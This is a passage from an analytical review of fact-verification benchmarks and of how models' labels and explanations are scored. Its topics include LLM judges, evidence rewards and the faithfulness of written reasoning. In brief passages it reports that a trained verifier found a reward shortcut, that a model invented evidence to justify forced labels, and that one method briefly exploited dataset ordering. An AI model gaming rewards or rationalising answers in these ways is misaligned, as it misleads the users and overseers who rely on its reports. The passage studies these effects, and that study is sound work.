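The top two teams are only three claims apart, with 192 and 189 of the 352 test claims. Yet their justification scores, which compare their explanations with the reference explanations, differ by more than 12 points. This doesn't affect the ranking because the organisers report the justification score for information only. HUMANE also gains little from its better evidence, since a recall of 0.9 counts no more than a recall of 0.3. At the bottom of the table, fv ranks above the baseline even though its evidence and explanations both score slightly lower.

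### Most of the claims are false

In the test set, 78.1% of the claims are refuted, because fact-checkers tend to choose claims that look false. A program that always answered "refuted" would therefore get 78.1% of the labels right. This makes label accuracy a weak measure of performance here. It also means that a winning score of 0.5455, which counts labels only when the evidence is good, is better than it may look.

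Requiring evidence stops such a program from winning without a search, but guessing "refuted" is still an advantage. HUMANE got credit for 57% of the refuted claims. If it had kept the same evidence and answered "refuted" every time, it would still have scored at least 0.44, enough for second place.

The rarer labels hardly affect the ranking, so a team can almost ignore them and still win. Only about 21 test claims are labeled "not enough evidence" and about seven "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". HUMANE received no credit for any of the 21. The baseline did best on those, with a score of 0.19, or about four claims. Explanations may matter most for claims with these two labels, since a reader needs to know what is missing or where the sources disagree.

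Some systems may also have benefited from what their models learned in training. HUMANE and AIC CTU wrote each question and its answer in a single step, and Cao and colleagues could not tell whether the answers came from the retrieved pages or from the models' memory. They compared scores on claims from before and after January 2025, when the training data of HUMANE's model ends. HUMANE scored higher on the newer claims (0.73 compared with 0.53), the opposite of what would be expected if it relied heavily on memory. But there were only 22 newer claims, and evidence for recent events may be easier to find.

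### Do people agree with the evidence score?

The five teams that wrote papers about their systems also helped check the automatic evidence score. Two teams independently rated each sample of evidence from 0 to 5 for coverage and relevance, giving 250 ratings. Cao and colleagues report Spearman correlations as well as Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

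| Comparison | Coverage, Spearman | Coverage, Pearson | Relevance, Spearman | Relevance, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.499 | 0.516 | 0.529 | 0.578 |
| Automatic score with people | 0.310 | 0.325 | 0.319 | 0.355 |

People agreed with one another only moderately, so no automatic score could match them all closely. Still, the LLM judge was clearly worse at matching a person's ratings than a second person was. This makes the AVerImaTeC score less reliable, because the evidence score determines which correct labels count.

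The judge's agreement with people also varied greatly between teams. For coverage, the Spearman correlation was 0.575 on REVEAL's evidence but only 0.06 on evidence from HUMANE, the winning team. HUMANE submitted only text, while some of the reference evidence included the image from the claim. Raters were supposed to lower the coverage score for a missing image, but they often considered the text sufficient. The judge compares evidence with the references more rigidly, so it may have scored good evidence from HUMANE too low.

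The human ratings also raise doubts about which system should rank second. Average coverage was 4.0 for HUMANE, 3.84 for AIC CTU and 3.5 for ADA-AGGR, although ADA-AGGR's AVerImaTeC score was far higher than AIC CTU's. Cao and colleagues write that the ratings largely agree with the ranking, but there they list AIC CTU second and ADA-AGGR third, the reverse of the published results. The averages are only a rough guide, because each team contributed evidence for 25 claims and the organisers chose samples to cover the full range of automatic scores. A team's sample may therefore be better or worse than its usual evidence.

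### What the justification score measures

All these ratings concern evidence. Cao and colleagues report no human check of the justification score. They used Ev2R for explanations because ROUGE had proved too inflexible and Ev2R had agreed better with human judgements, but the human ratings in the Ev2R study were also of evidence. The informal reading of 20 explanations in 2023 tested METEOR, not Ev2R. HUMANE's 12-point lead therefore shows that an LLM judge scored its explanations as closer matches to the references, but it is unknown whether people would find them better.

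Comparing facts can still go wrong, as in the earlier net income example. A judge might split the reference explanation into four facts: net income was 50 million in 2022, it was 54 million in 2023, the rise was 8%, and the rise was not 12%.

- System A correctly calculated 8% and concluded that the claim overstated the rise, but it didn't give the income for each year. It covers two facts, for a recall of 0.50.
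- System B reversed the two years and covers only the last fact, for a recall of 0.25.
- System C copied the reference but gave the rise as 4%. It covers three facts, for a recall of 0.75.

Unlike word overlap, recall ranks A above B. It still ranks C first, because the wrong calculation makes C miss only one fact out of four. Adding precision would not change the order much, since most of what C states is correct. To catch the error, the judge would have to identify the fact the conclusion depends on.

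A high justification score may also depend mainly on good retrieval. The systems rank almost the same by justification score as by evidence score, with only XxP and REVEAL swapped. This is to be expected if the reference explanations mostly restate the evidence, because a system that fails to retrieve a fact is unlikely to include it in a grounded explanation.

The score doesn't measure faithfulness either. In the 2026 baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash first chooses a label from the collected evidence. In a separate step, the same model then explains that label using the question-answer pairs. Its explanation could match the reference perfectly even if the model had chosen the label by assuming that most such claims are false.

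## FinDVer and SciTab: right labels without checked reasons

*FinDVer* (2024), a benchmark about company finances, requires an explanation for every claim, but its results table reports only how many labels each model got right. The AVerImaTeC organisers did score explanations, but they left those scores out of the ranking.

FinDVer has 2,400 claims that experts wrote about long financial reports containing both text and tables. Some claims only require finding information in the report, while others require calculation or knowledge of finance. A system must return a label, either "entailed" (supported) or "refuted", and an explanation of its reasoning. There is no label for insufficient evidence.

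The reference explanations follow a template that gives numbered facts from the report, then the reasoning steps, then the label. Annotators agreed on 90.3% of labels, and reviewers revised 347 examples, about one in seven. The agreement figure covers only labels, so it doesn't show whether two experts would give the same reasons.

### One numerical claim and four kinds of error

Suppose a claim states that a company's net interest expense fell by more than 20% in 2023. Net interest expense is the interest a company pays minus the interest it earns. With invented figures, an explanation in FinDVer's format would look like this:

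1. Fact: interest expense was 90 million in 2022 and 84 million in 2023.
2. Fact: interest income was 10 million in 2022 and 24 million in 2023.
3. Step: net interest expense was 90 − 10 = 80 million in 2022 and 84 − 24 = 60 million in 2023.
4. Step: it fell by (80 − 60) / 80 = 25%, which is more than 20%.
5. Label: entailed.

On real claims, GPT-4o had the best label accuracy of the models, at 76.2%, compared with 93.3% for human experts. GPT-4o is an old model, so this gap is mainly of historical interest. The team also assigned a random label whenever a model's output had no readable label. Since there were only two labels, about half of these random labels would be correct.

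The team read explanations for 75 claims, all of which the model had labelled wrongly. They found four types of error, and each could occur in the interest example:

| Type of error | Example | Calculated fall | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the wrong information | Reads the 2023 interest income as 14 million | 12.5% | Refuted (wrong) |
| Lacking financial knowledge | Doesn't subtract interest income | 6.7% | Refuted (wrong) |
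| Faulty numerical reasoning | Divides the fall by the 2023 figure | 33.3% | Entailed (right) |
| Faulty computation | Works out 20 / 80 as 40% | 40% | Entailed (right) |

The two calculation mistakes leave the label correct, so someone who reads only mislabelled claims would miss them. FinDVer therefore gives some idea of why models mislabel claims, but it doesn't show how often they reach the correct label through faulty reasoning.

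The share of correct labels reached without sound reasoning can be large. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models judged answers proposed by other models. Reviewers read the reasoning behind correct judgements and called 30% to 75% of a weak judge's correct rejections "lucky", depending on the format, because the judge had not done the work to justify them. Some stronger judges did that work almost every time. FinDVer's task is different, so these percentages don't apply to it, but reviewers could have read the reasoning there in the same way.

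A system can also do well on FinDVer's labels without writing any explanation. In *FISCAL*, Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer only "yes" or "no". It judged 75.6% of the claims that require finding information correctly, compared with 78.5% for GPT-4o and 80.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These percentages can't all come from the same number of claims, so the models may have been tested on different samples. The small model's precision and recall show that it leaned towards "no", since it recognized only 58% of the entailed claims but rejected about 93% of the refuted ones.

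*FinReasoning* (2026), a newer financial benchmark, separately scores whether a model locates an error in a financial text and how well it explains the error. Separate scores are useful because they can rank models differently. GLM-4.6 located 49.8% of errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 24.4%, but an LLM judge scored Claude's explanations higher, at 89.8 compared with 83.2.

### How much can guessing add?

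With two equally common labels, a model that guesses is right half the time. Suppose it reasons correctly on a share r of the claims and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is:

accuracy = r + (1 − r) / 2

An accuracy of 76.2% then gives r = 2 × 0.762 − 1 = 0.524. The model would reason correctly on 52.4% of claims and guess on the other 47.6%. Half of those guesses would be right, so nearly a third of its correct labels would come from guessing.

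This is an illustration, not an estimate of how GPT-4o worked. The answer depends heavily on how often a model is right when it doesn't reason correctly. If that rate is g, then r = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g), and the same 76.2% can mean very different things:

| How often the model is right without correct reasoning | Share of claims with correct reasoning |
|---|---|
| Never | 76.2% |
| Half the time | 52.4% |
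| 60% of the time | 40.5% |

A rate of 60% is plausible. On FEVEROUS, the models that Bernardelle and colleagues tested did at least that well from the claims alone. But a model that consistently misreads tables could do worse than chance on the claims whose tables it misreads, which would raise r.

A third label lowers the accuracy of random guessing to one in three, but a model can do better by always choosing the most common label, as in AVerImaTeC. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), that strategy gets 50.4% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.22 on a three-label set of scientific claims.

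Models can also favour one label without always choosing it. *FinVerBench* (2026) tests models on financial statements from 43 large American companies, some with errors inserted. Many models detected the errors but also flagged clean statements, so their successes overstate how well they could tell flawed statements from clean ones.

### Reasoning before answering

FinDVer tested GPT-4o with passages retrieved from the report. The model got 69.4% of labels right when it answered directly and 75.3% when it reasoned first. The instruction to reason probably helped, but the higher accuracy doesn't show that the written reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its labels.

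The model labeled more than two thirds of the claims correctly without writing any reasoning. When asked to reason, it may have reached many of those labels in the same way and written text that merely agreed with them. We can't tell from the net gain of 5.9 points how many individual labels changed, or why the others stayed the same.

The text can also help a model reach the right answer without fully explaining how it did so. In the interest example, writing down the two net figures makes the subtraction easier to get right, but the label may still depend on something missing from the text. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) therefore describes visible reasoning as suggestive evidence of a model's mechanism, not proof.

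Experiments on other models give reasons for caution about written explanations. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracked the answers of models that read both text and images. Many settled on their final answer early, and their later reasoning often reinforced it. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) forced wrong labels on a fact-verification model, which sometimes justified them by selecting convenient details or inventing evidence. Only a direct test could show whether GPT-4o did anything similar on FinDVer.

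### SciTab: which cells decide the claim?

An explanation is easier to score if the model only has to point to evidence. SciTab is a set of 1,224 claims about tables in computer science papers. The supported claims come from the papers themselves. A language model wrote the refuted claims and the ones that can't be judged from the table, and people checked them. The original benchmark scores only labels, and models have become better at predicting them. On the three-label version, *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.71 for its best system and 0.65 for GPT-4.

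Ho, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Table-Text Alignment*, extended SciTab with annotations of table cells. Four researchers reviewed the 868 supported and refuted claims, set aside or revised unclear ones, and marked the smallest set of cells needed to determine each label. The team then removed claims with missing values and claims for which every cell had been marked, leaving 372.

The cell score is an F1 score for the overlap between the model's cells and the annotator's. When a second annotator marked cells for 137 claims, the overlap with the first was 78.0 out of 100. The models did much worse, even when prompted to reason step by step:

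| Model | Label score | Cell score | Right label, exactly the same cells | Right label, cell score of at least 50 | Right label, cell score below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.9 | 36.8 | 0% | 26.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.5 | 50.8 | 4.6% | 44.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 34.8 | 0% | 30.0% | 58.0% |

The last three columns are shares of all claims. Ho and colleagues tested GPT-4o on only 100 claims to save money. It got 88 labels right but never listed exactly the annotator's cells. Even by the looser standard, it listed the wrong cells for 58 of those 88 claims. They conclude that the models' labels do not seem to come from faithful reasoning.

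### Could other cells also be enough?

That conclusion goes further than the results allow. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a claim may have several valid reasoning paths. One example is the SciTab claim, printed in their paper, that residual connections, a change to a translation model's design, brought no improvement on several tasks. The table shows accuracy on one task rising from 92.0 to 92.5 in one layer and from 91.9 to 92.4 in another. Either pair of numbers refutes the claim, but two people who chose different pairs would have no cells in common.

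The scoring can also fail a model for listing extra cells. If an annotator marks two cells and a model lists those two plus five others, it scores 44, below the cutoff. The model may have read the right numbers and then included the rest of the row. It also has to give each cell's row and column number, an unfamiliar format that makes counting errors likely. This may partly explain why GPT-4o had no exact matches.

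Using the cells to judge faithfulness has a more basic problem. Ho and colleagues describe labelling and cell selection as separate tasks, and the input for cell selection is just the claim and the table, so the model isn't explaining a label it has already given. Its list of cells can be poor even if it used the right cells when labelling, or excellent even if it guessed the label.

The published percentages are weak evidence that the ability to label claims correctly is only loosely connected to the ability to find the right cells. If a model needs the right cells to get the label right, its cell lists should be better for the claims it labels correctly. That was clearly true for only one of the five language models, Qwen 2.5 72B, which had acceptable cells for 57% of its right labels and 40% of its wrong ones. Llama 3.1 70B had acceptable cells for 35% of its right labels and 40% of its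 wrong ones. GPT-4o had them for 34% of its right labels and seven of its 12 wrong ones, though 12 claims are too few to mean much.

Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, tested a similar objection by checking whether reasons that differed from an expert's were still valid. They used 84 false health claims that misrepresent real studies, each with an expert's explanation of the problem. They split every explanation into separate criticisms, each made up of a type of fallacy and the facts behind it. A model's criticism matched the expert's if it named the same fallacy and had similar content. For model criticisms that didn't match, they checked whether the study supported the criticism and whether it was relevant and sufficient to justify the label.

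| Model | Criticisms | Matched the expert's | Accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 158 | 19.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 127 | 10.2% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 11.9% | 86.9% |

Most of the criticisms that would have failed a comparison with the expert's were still acceptable. The acceptance rates may be too high, because the three models being tested also judged relevance and sufficiency, and the one researcher who checked the criticisms against the studies knew which model had written each. But even if the true rates are much lower, comparing criticisms with a single reference explanation would still mean rejecting many good reasons.

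The results also show why a sound explanation based on the evidence may not describe how a model chose its label. Without seeing the scientific study, the three models labelled 77% to 85% of the claims "incorrect", which was always the right answer. With the full study and detailed instructions, the range was 45% to 75%. The models may have remembered the claims or tended to distrust them, but either way they often didn't need the evidence to choose the label.

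### Testing each claim with two versions of the evidence

Another way to expose labels that a model gets right by luck is to change the evidence. *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,664 examples from 180 scientific papers. For most of the claims, annotators altered the table or figure so that it no longer supported the claim, for example by changing a number or swapping the labels on a graph. Each of these claims then appears with both labels, as in the symmetric test set that Schuster and colleagues built from FEVER.

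The main score for labelling, pair accuracy, gives credit only if a model labels both versions correctly. Models that do fairly well on single labels can score badly on it. The organisers' run of Qwen3-VL-8B had a macro-F1 of 72.1 but a pair accuracy of only 46.9%. If macro-F1 roughly equals accuracy here, the model gave both versions the same label in about half the pairs.

Later models almost solved the task. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pair accuracy of 98.2% for Claude Fable 5. However, part of this success comes from a rule based on how the dataset is built. When the same claim appears twice, the rule labels the version with the higher support score "supported" and the other "refuted". On the development set, this raised the pair accuracy of the paper's combined models from 72.2% to 93.5%, and the 98.2% result appears to use it too. The rule is legitimate in the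 competition, but a fact-checker with one table wouldn't know that exactly one of two versions was genuine.

Bao and colleagues also noticed that the development file always lists the supported version first. A system that uses this order can get the labels right without looking at the evidence, and one of their methods briefly benefited from it. Their main findings exclude results that depended on the order.

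### Veri-R1: rewarding evidence during training

Researchers can also use evidence in training, so that a model gets less reward for a correct label alone. For tables, *From Table to Cell* (2026) rewards a model for attending to cells that people have confirmed are relevant. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to claims that a model has to search for text to check. Its training claims come from FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER.

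The model can search up to three times, writes its reasoning after each search, and finally returns a label and a list of evidence. Training uses reinforcement learning: the model makes several attempts at a claim, each attempt receives a reward, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what the better attempts did. The reward is:

R = 2 · I(ŷ = y) · w + |Ê ∩ E| / |Ê ∪ E| + F

Here I(ŷ = y) is 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise. Ê is the evidence the model cites and E is the correct evidence, so the fraction is highest when the two lists are identical. F is 1 if the output follows the required format. The weight w limits the credit for the label. For supported and refuted claims, w is 1 if the model cites all the correct evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. For "not enough info" claims, w is always 1.

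Take a supported claim that needs two sentences of evidence, and assume the format is correct:

| Label | Evidence cited | Label reward | Evidence reward | Total with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Both sentences | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Right | Both, plus two irrelevant ones | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | Both sentences | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Only one of the two | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The reward here is lower for a right label with half the evidence than for a wrong label with all of it. The FEVER score would be zero in both cases. Irrelevant extra sentences also lower the reward, but they don't affect the FEVER score.

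He et al. trained small models from the Qwen and Llama families. The table below shows results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 before and after training. In the last column, an answer counts as correct only if it has the right label and all the right evidence with nothing extra, except that "not enough info" claims don't need complete evidence.

| Dataset | Right label | Right label and all the evidence | Right label and no extra evidence |
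|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 49.6% → 61.2% | 24.2% → 36.3% | 16.9% → 28.9% |
| EX-FEVER | 42.7% → 61.1% | 19.9% → 32.5% | 17.6% → 31.7% |
| FEVER | 62.8% → 69.6% | 47.2% → 55.9% | 19.0% → 49.1% |
| SciFact | 54.4% → 63.4% | 37.3% → 43.2% | 22.8% → 38.8% |
| HOVER | 62.3% → 63.7% | 50.5% → 55.1% | 46.3% → 53.7% |

The 30-point gain on FEVER is the largest, but most of it comes from leaving out unnecessary sentences. The share of claims with the right label and all the evidence rose by less than nine points. On SciFact and EX-FEVER, more than half of the gain in the last column comes from "not enough info" claims, which have a weaker evidence requirement. After training, the model met the strictest standard for 90% of these claims in SciFact but only 11% of the supported ones.

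The figures aren't directly comparable with other results on these datasets because He et al. kept only examples for which GPT-4o, given the necessary information, produced exactly the right label and evidence. This filter removed about 30% of the data, including some bad annotations but probably also some difficult claims.

Removing parts of the reward eventually made Qwen's evidence worse, as expected. Without the evidence reward, the quality of its evidence improved for about 40 training steps and then declined. Without the weight w, Qwen began to cite complete evidence less often after about 60 steps, which He and colleagues interpret as the model finding a shortcut. Training the same model to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4o barely helped. On FEVER, the strictest score rose only from 19.0% to 19.9%. He and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned what such reasoning looks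 like without learning to check claims.

The reward depends on the label, the list of evidence and the format, but not on the content of the reasoning, so a model could earn all 4 points with a muddled argument. Citing the right sentences also doesn't prove that the model used them. Deng and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Llama model that cited evidence well, but most of its labels stayed the same when they deleted that evidence.

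Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, also reward intermediate steps. Their system, ProFact, splits an AVeriTeC claim into questions, searches for answers and then chooses a label. It earns rewards for the right label and for questions and answers that resemble the annotators'. Without the intermediate rewards, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's label accuracy fell from 70.2% to 62.8%, and its AVeriTeC score fell from 48.0% to 31.0%.

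The seven-point gain in label accuracy is a better sign that the intermediate rewards helped than the larger drop in the AVeriTeC score. ProFact's rewards use METEOR to compare its questions and answers with the reference ones, as the original AVeriTeC score did, so training directly rewarded what the score measures. In the 2024 competition, that measure was also almost unrelated to people's ratings of the evidence.

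## M2-Verify: three ways of scoring that disagree

In *M2-Verify*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored explanations from the same models using word overlap with a reference explanation, an LLM judge, and expert ratings. On medical claims, the model that the judge rated best had the lowest word overlap of the six models with both scores.

M2-Verify has 469,264 claims about figures in scientific papers. Of these, 15,953 are medical and 453,311 come from 16 other fields, such as physics and economics. The evidence for each claim is a figure and its caption, and the label is supported or refuted.

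### Claims and explanations written by models

A dataset this large is only possible because language models did most of the writing:

1. The researchers took figures from two existing collections. For the medical set, they kept only figures from which the paper drew an explicit conclusion, using a verb such as "show" or "demonstrate".
2. A model from Google's Gemma family read the figure, the caption and the paragraph that cites the figure, then wrote out the main claim. The researchers assumed that claims from published papers were supported.
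3. They discarded claims that a model could check from the caption alone.
4. To get refuted claims, they altered supported ones. The medical set has seven kinds of change, such as swapping normal for abnormal, changing a tumour from 2 cm to 4 cm, or moving a finding to a neighbouring part of the body. The general set uses simpler negations.
5. The model received the figure, caption, claim and correct label, and explained in about 100 words why the label was right.
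6. An LLM judge rated from 1 to 10 how well the figure and caption justified the label. The researchers discarded anything rated 4 or lower.

The prompt for the last step doesn't include the explanation, so this filter could remove a bad claim but not a bad explanation of a good claim.

The second step causes a different problem, because the model that wrote the claim had read a paragraph that the tested systems never see. One claim is that a CT scan eight months after a single dose of chemotherapy shows stable disease. The caption gives only the dates of two scans, February and October 2015. The dates match the eight months, but the caption doesn't mention chemotherapy, and a scan can't show how many doses a patient received. A fully grounded explanation would have to leave the part about chemotherapy unconfirmed.

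Experts then checked samples of the data. When they could see the labels of 1,295 claims, they accepted 84.9% of the medical labels and 79.2% of the general ones. A different group read 1,096 explanations and accepted 84.8% of the medical ones and 72.6% of the general ones.

These figures may be too high. In a smaller test on 200 claims, pairs of experts labeled the claims without seeing the dataset's label, and they agreed with each other on only 65.4% of the medical claims. Ansari and colleagues think experts did better with the label visible because the task was easier. But the label may also have swayed them, and the experts who checked explanations saw both the label and an argument for it.

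### What a faulty reference does to a score

If a share q of the reference explanations is sound, a system's average score is:

average = q · S + (1 − q) · U

S is its average score against sound references and U its average against unsound ones. Suppose one system writes careful explanations, while another tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the references. With invented values for S and U, and the experts' acceptance rates for q, the averages are:

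| System | S | U | Medical average (q = 0.848) | General average (q = 0.726) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 35 | 25 | 33.5 | 32.3 |
| Makes the same mistakes | 32 | 35 | 32.5 | 32.8 |

Of the same two systems, the careful one scores higher on the medical set and lower on the general set. The other system scores higher whenever its lead on unsound references is more than q / (1 − q) times its deficit on sound ones. The value of q / (1 − q) is 5.6 for the medical set and 2.6 for the general set.

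Random mistakes would matter less, since they would lower every system's score by a similar amount and mostly preserve the ranking. The risk is greatest for a system that resembles the model that wrote the reference explanations or was trained on them. None of the models whose explanations Ansari and colleagues scored is from the Gemma family, but they all received almost the same prompt as the model that wrote the references.

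### The three scores

The main overlap score is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. The judge, DeepSeek-3.2, doesn't see the reference, so faulty references can't affect its scores. It rates each explanation from 1 to 10 on five criteria:

- Correctness: the facts are accurate, with no invented details.
- Completeness: the explanation includes every step needed to justify the claim.
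- Entailment: it follows from the figure and caption.
- Relevance: it stays on the subject.
- Clarity: it is well organized and easy to understand.

For the third score, 20 experts rated 240 explanations from three of the models on how well grounded each was, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it.

| Model | ROUGE-L, medical | ROUGE-L, general | Judge's correctness, medical | Judge's correctness, general | Experts |
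|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 32.95 | 32.12 | 7.83 | 5.58 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.60 | 27.92 | 8.46 | 7.01 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.76 | 27.48 | 7.19 | 3.99 | 3.38 |
| InternVL3-8B | 31.64 | 29.60 | 7.70 | 5.72 | – |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 31.05 | 27.49 | 7.39 | 4.79 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.24 | 27.98 | 9.43 | 6.90 | 3.54 |

(For the judge's general scores, the paper lists an older Qwen model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which may be a misprint.)

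Pixtral has the highest ROUGE-L on both sets, but on the medical set the judge scores GPT-5-mini highest on all five criteria. The Spearman correlation between ROUGE-L and the judge's correctness score on that set is −0.09, so the two rankings of the models are almost unrelated. The overlap scores also disagree with each other, since InternVL3 has the highest METEOR on both sets.

### Which differences are large enough to rely on?

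The experts' ratings are too close to separate the three models. If each model contributed 80 explanations and the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.3 between two models. The largest gap is 0.16, and confirming a difference that small would take about 300 ratings per model. The experts ranked the models in the same order as the judge did, but there are only six possible orders, so this is weak support for the judge.

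The judge's medical scores are much further apart. GPT-5-mini leads Pixtral by 1.6 points on correctness and Qwen2.5-VL by 2.2. The medical test set has about 3,200 claims, and if the judge scored all of them, chance can't explain these gaps. They could still come from a bias in the judge. The gap between GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL is 25% of the judge's scale but 4% of the experts' scale. However, the experts' averages appear to include general claims as well. Either the judge gives lower scores for errors that the experts missed, or it gives higher scores for something that the experts didn't value.

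The judge may also have had trouble checking the facts. Its prompt has a place for the figure, but DeepSeek-3.2 was released as a text-only model, and Ansari and colleagues don't explain how it read images. A judge that couldn't see an X-ray would have to rely on the caption and on how convincing the explanation sounded.

Pixtral's ROUGE-L lead of 0.35 over GPT-4o-mini on the medical set is too small to matter. Its lead of 2.5 over InternVL3 on the general set is probably not due to chance, given the number of claims, but it may only mean that Pixtral's explanations are worded more like Gemma's.

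### Better explanations, worse labels

GPT-5-mini has the best-judged medical explanations and the worst medical labels of the six models:

| Model | Label Micro-F1 | Label Macro-F1 | Altered claims recognized as refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5 | 73.0 | – |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.8 | 69.6 | 37.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 75.9 | 69.6 | 42.0% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 72.3 | 65.8 | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.3 | 70.4 | 72.5% |
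| GPT-5-mini | 67.3 | 67.2 | – |

Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every claim gets exactly one label. Pixtral beats GPT-5-mini by 8.6 points on Micro-F1. On Macro-F1, which gives both labels equal weight, the lead shrinks to 2.4 points, and GPT-5-mini is no longer last.

The last column, which gives the average for the seven kinds of altered medical claim, helps explain the difference. Pixtral recognized well under half of these claims, and only 26% of those that moved a finding to a neighbouring part of the body. It gets much of its accuracy by answering "supported" too often.

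The wording of the label prompt may have hurt GPT-5-mini's results, because the prompt asks whether "the caption supports the claim" and allows only a yes or no. The researchers had removed claims that the caption alone could settle, so a model that took the question literally would often answer "no" to a supported claim. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### Which label did the models explain?

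The models answered yes or no to one prompt and wrote their explanations in response to another. The second prompt supplied a label, and the models had to explain why it was appropriate. Ansari and colleagues don't say whether this was the correct label or the model's own prediction. Their abstract refers to models explaining "their alignment decisions", which suggests predicted labels. But the prompt is nearly identical to the one used to write the reference explanations, and that prompt supplied the correct labels.

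The scores give another clue. GPT-5-mini got about 32.7% of the medical labels wrong. If it was explaining its own labels, then about a third of its explanations defended a wrong answer, yet the average for correctness was 9.43 out of 10. Even if every explanation of a right label had earned a 10, the others would have averaged:

(9.43 − 0.673 × 10) / 0.327 ≈ 8.3

So either the models received the correct labels, or the judge gave very high marks for correctness to explanations of wrong ones.

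If the models were given the correct labels, they only had to justify them, so it isn't surprising that a model can do this well but often choose the wrong label itself. The explanation scores also wouldn't measure how the model justifies its own wrong labels, which is what a user would see.

*ChartCheck* (Akhtar, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested both options by having a small language model write explanations about charts, once from the correct label and once from a predicted one. The team's best classifier got 75% of labels right on this test set, so at least a quarter of the predicted labels were probably wrong. With the predicted labels, ROUGE fell only from 38.7 to 37.9 and METEOR from 33.2 to 32.4. BLEU fell from 30.7 to 12.7, perhaps because it penalizes texts shorter than the reference. ROUGE and METEOR would therefore be of little use for telling whether the models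 in M2-Verify had received the right labels.

### ChartCheck, SciVer and MEVER

Other benchmarks that use charts and figures as evidence ask for different kinds of explanation:

| Benchmark | Who supplied the reference | How the researchers scored explanations |
|---|---|---|
| ChartCheck | Crowd workers wrote explanations | Overlap and similarity scores, plus human ratings of 100 |
| SciVer | Experts marked the evidence | They scored only the label |
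| MEVER | GPT-4o wrote explanations and people checked them | Overlap scores and an LLM judge |
| M2-Verify | Gemma models wrote explanations and people checked a sample | Overlap scores, an LLM judge, and expert ratings of 240 |

ChartCheck has 10,480 claims about charts from Wikimedia Commons, the media library used by Wikipedia. For each chart, workers wrote supported and refuted claims and explained each label, and a second group corrected the explanations. Postgraduate students then rated 100 explanations by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. They gave more than 90% the top rating for readability, coherence and lack of repetition, but about half of the explanations were completely wrong or had major errors, such as calling 45% "more than half".

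GPT-4V got about 73% of ChartCheck's labels right. If the 100 explanations are typical, wrong labels can account for at most about 27 of the roughly 50 bad ones. At least a fifth of its answers would then have the right label but a seriously wrong explanation.

*SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 claims about computer science papers. Experts marked the paragraphs, tables and charts needed to check each claim. The researchers prompted models to explain their reasoning before answering, but scored only the label. The best model, o4-mini, got 77.7% right, compared with 93.8% for experts. The researchers could have used the marked evidence to help assess the reasoning. When they gave GPT-4o-mini only that evidence, its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 73.3%.

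In SciVer, a model can give a defensible explanation and get no credit because its label is wrong. One claim is that HtmlRAG, a method for giving web pages to language models, excels on several datasets, "with its generative pruning strategy designed to improve" how the model handles mixed text and images. The experts labelled the claim supported. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "refuted" because the paper didn't connect the pruning strategy to the results. The claim is ambiguous about whether the two are connected, and the prompt had told the model to reject any ambiguous claim.

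Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *MEVER*, built a system that finds evidence, chooses a label and writes an explanation. They also created a dataset of 1,200 claims about charts in AI papers. Half the claims are taken from papers or are negations of those claims, and GPT-4o wrote their reference explanations after being told the correct label. For the other half, GPT-4o wrote both the claims and the explanations. Annotators checked all of them and corrected mistakes, whereas experts in M2-Verify could check only a tiny fraction.

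MEVER's training also pushes its explanations to agree with its labels. A second classifier predicts the label from the explanation's word probabilities, and training penalizes any difference between that prediction and the main classifier's. This makes explanations less likely to argue for the opposite label, but when the label is wrong, it also pushes explanations to support the wrong label.

### Do judges overlook mistakes in fluent text?

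The MEVER results allow a stronger test of leniency than those from M2-Verify, because Zhang and colleagues state that GPT-4o explained its own predicted labels. LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, judged the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5.

On the AI charts, GPT-4o's labels had a Macro-F1 of 41.7% with retrieved evidence and 51.0% with the correct evidence. Because the two labels are equally common, at least two in five of its labels were wrong even with the correct evidence. The judge gave GPT-4o's explanations an average of 4.19 for correctness. If every explanation of a right label had earned a 5, the explanations of wrong labels would still have averaged about 3. JustiLM, the earlier system by Zeng and Gao, had much better labels, with a Macro-F1 of about 65%, but its explanations scored 4.18.

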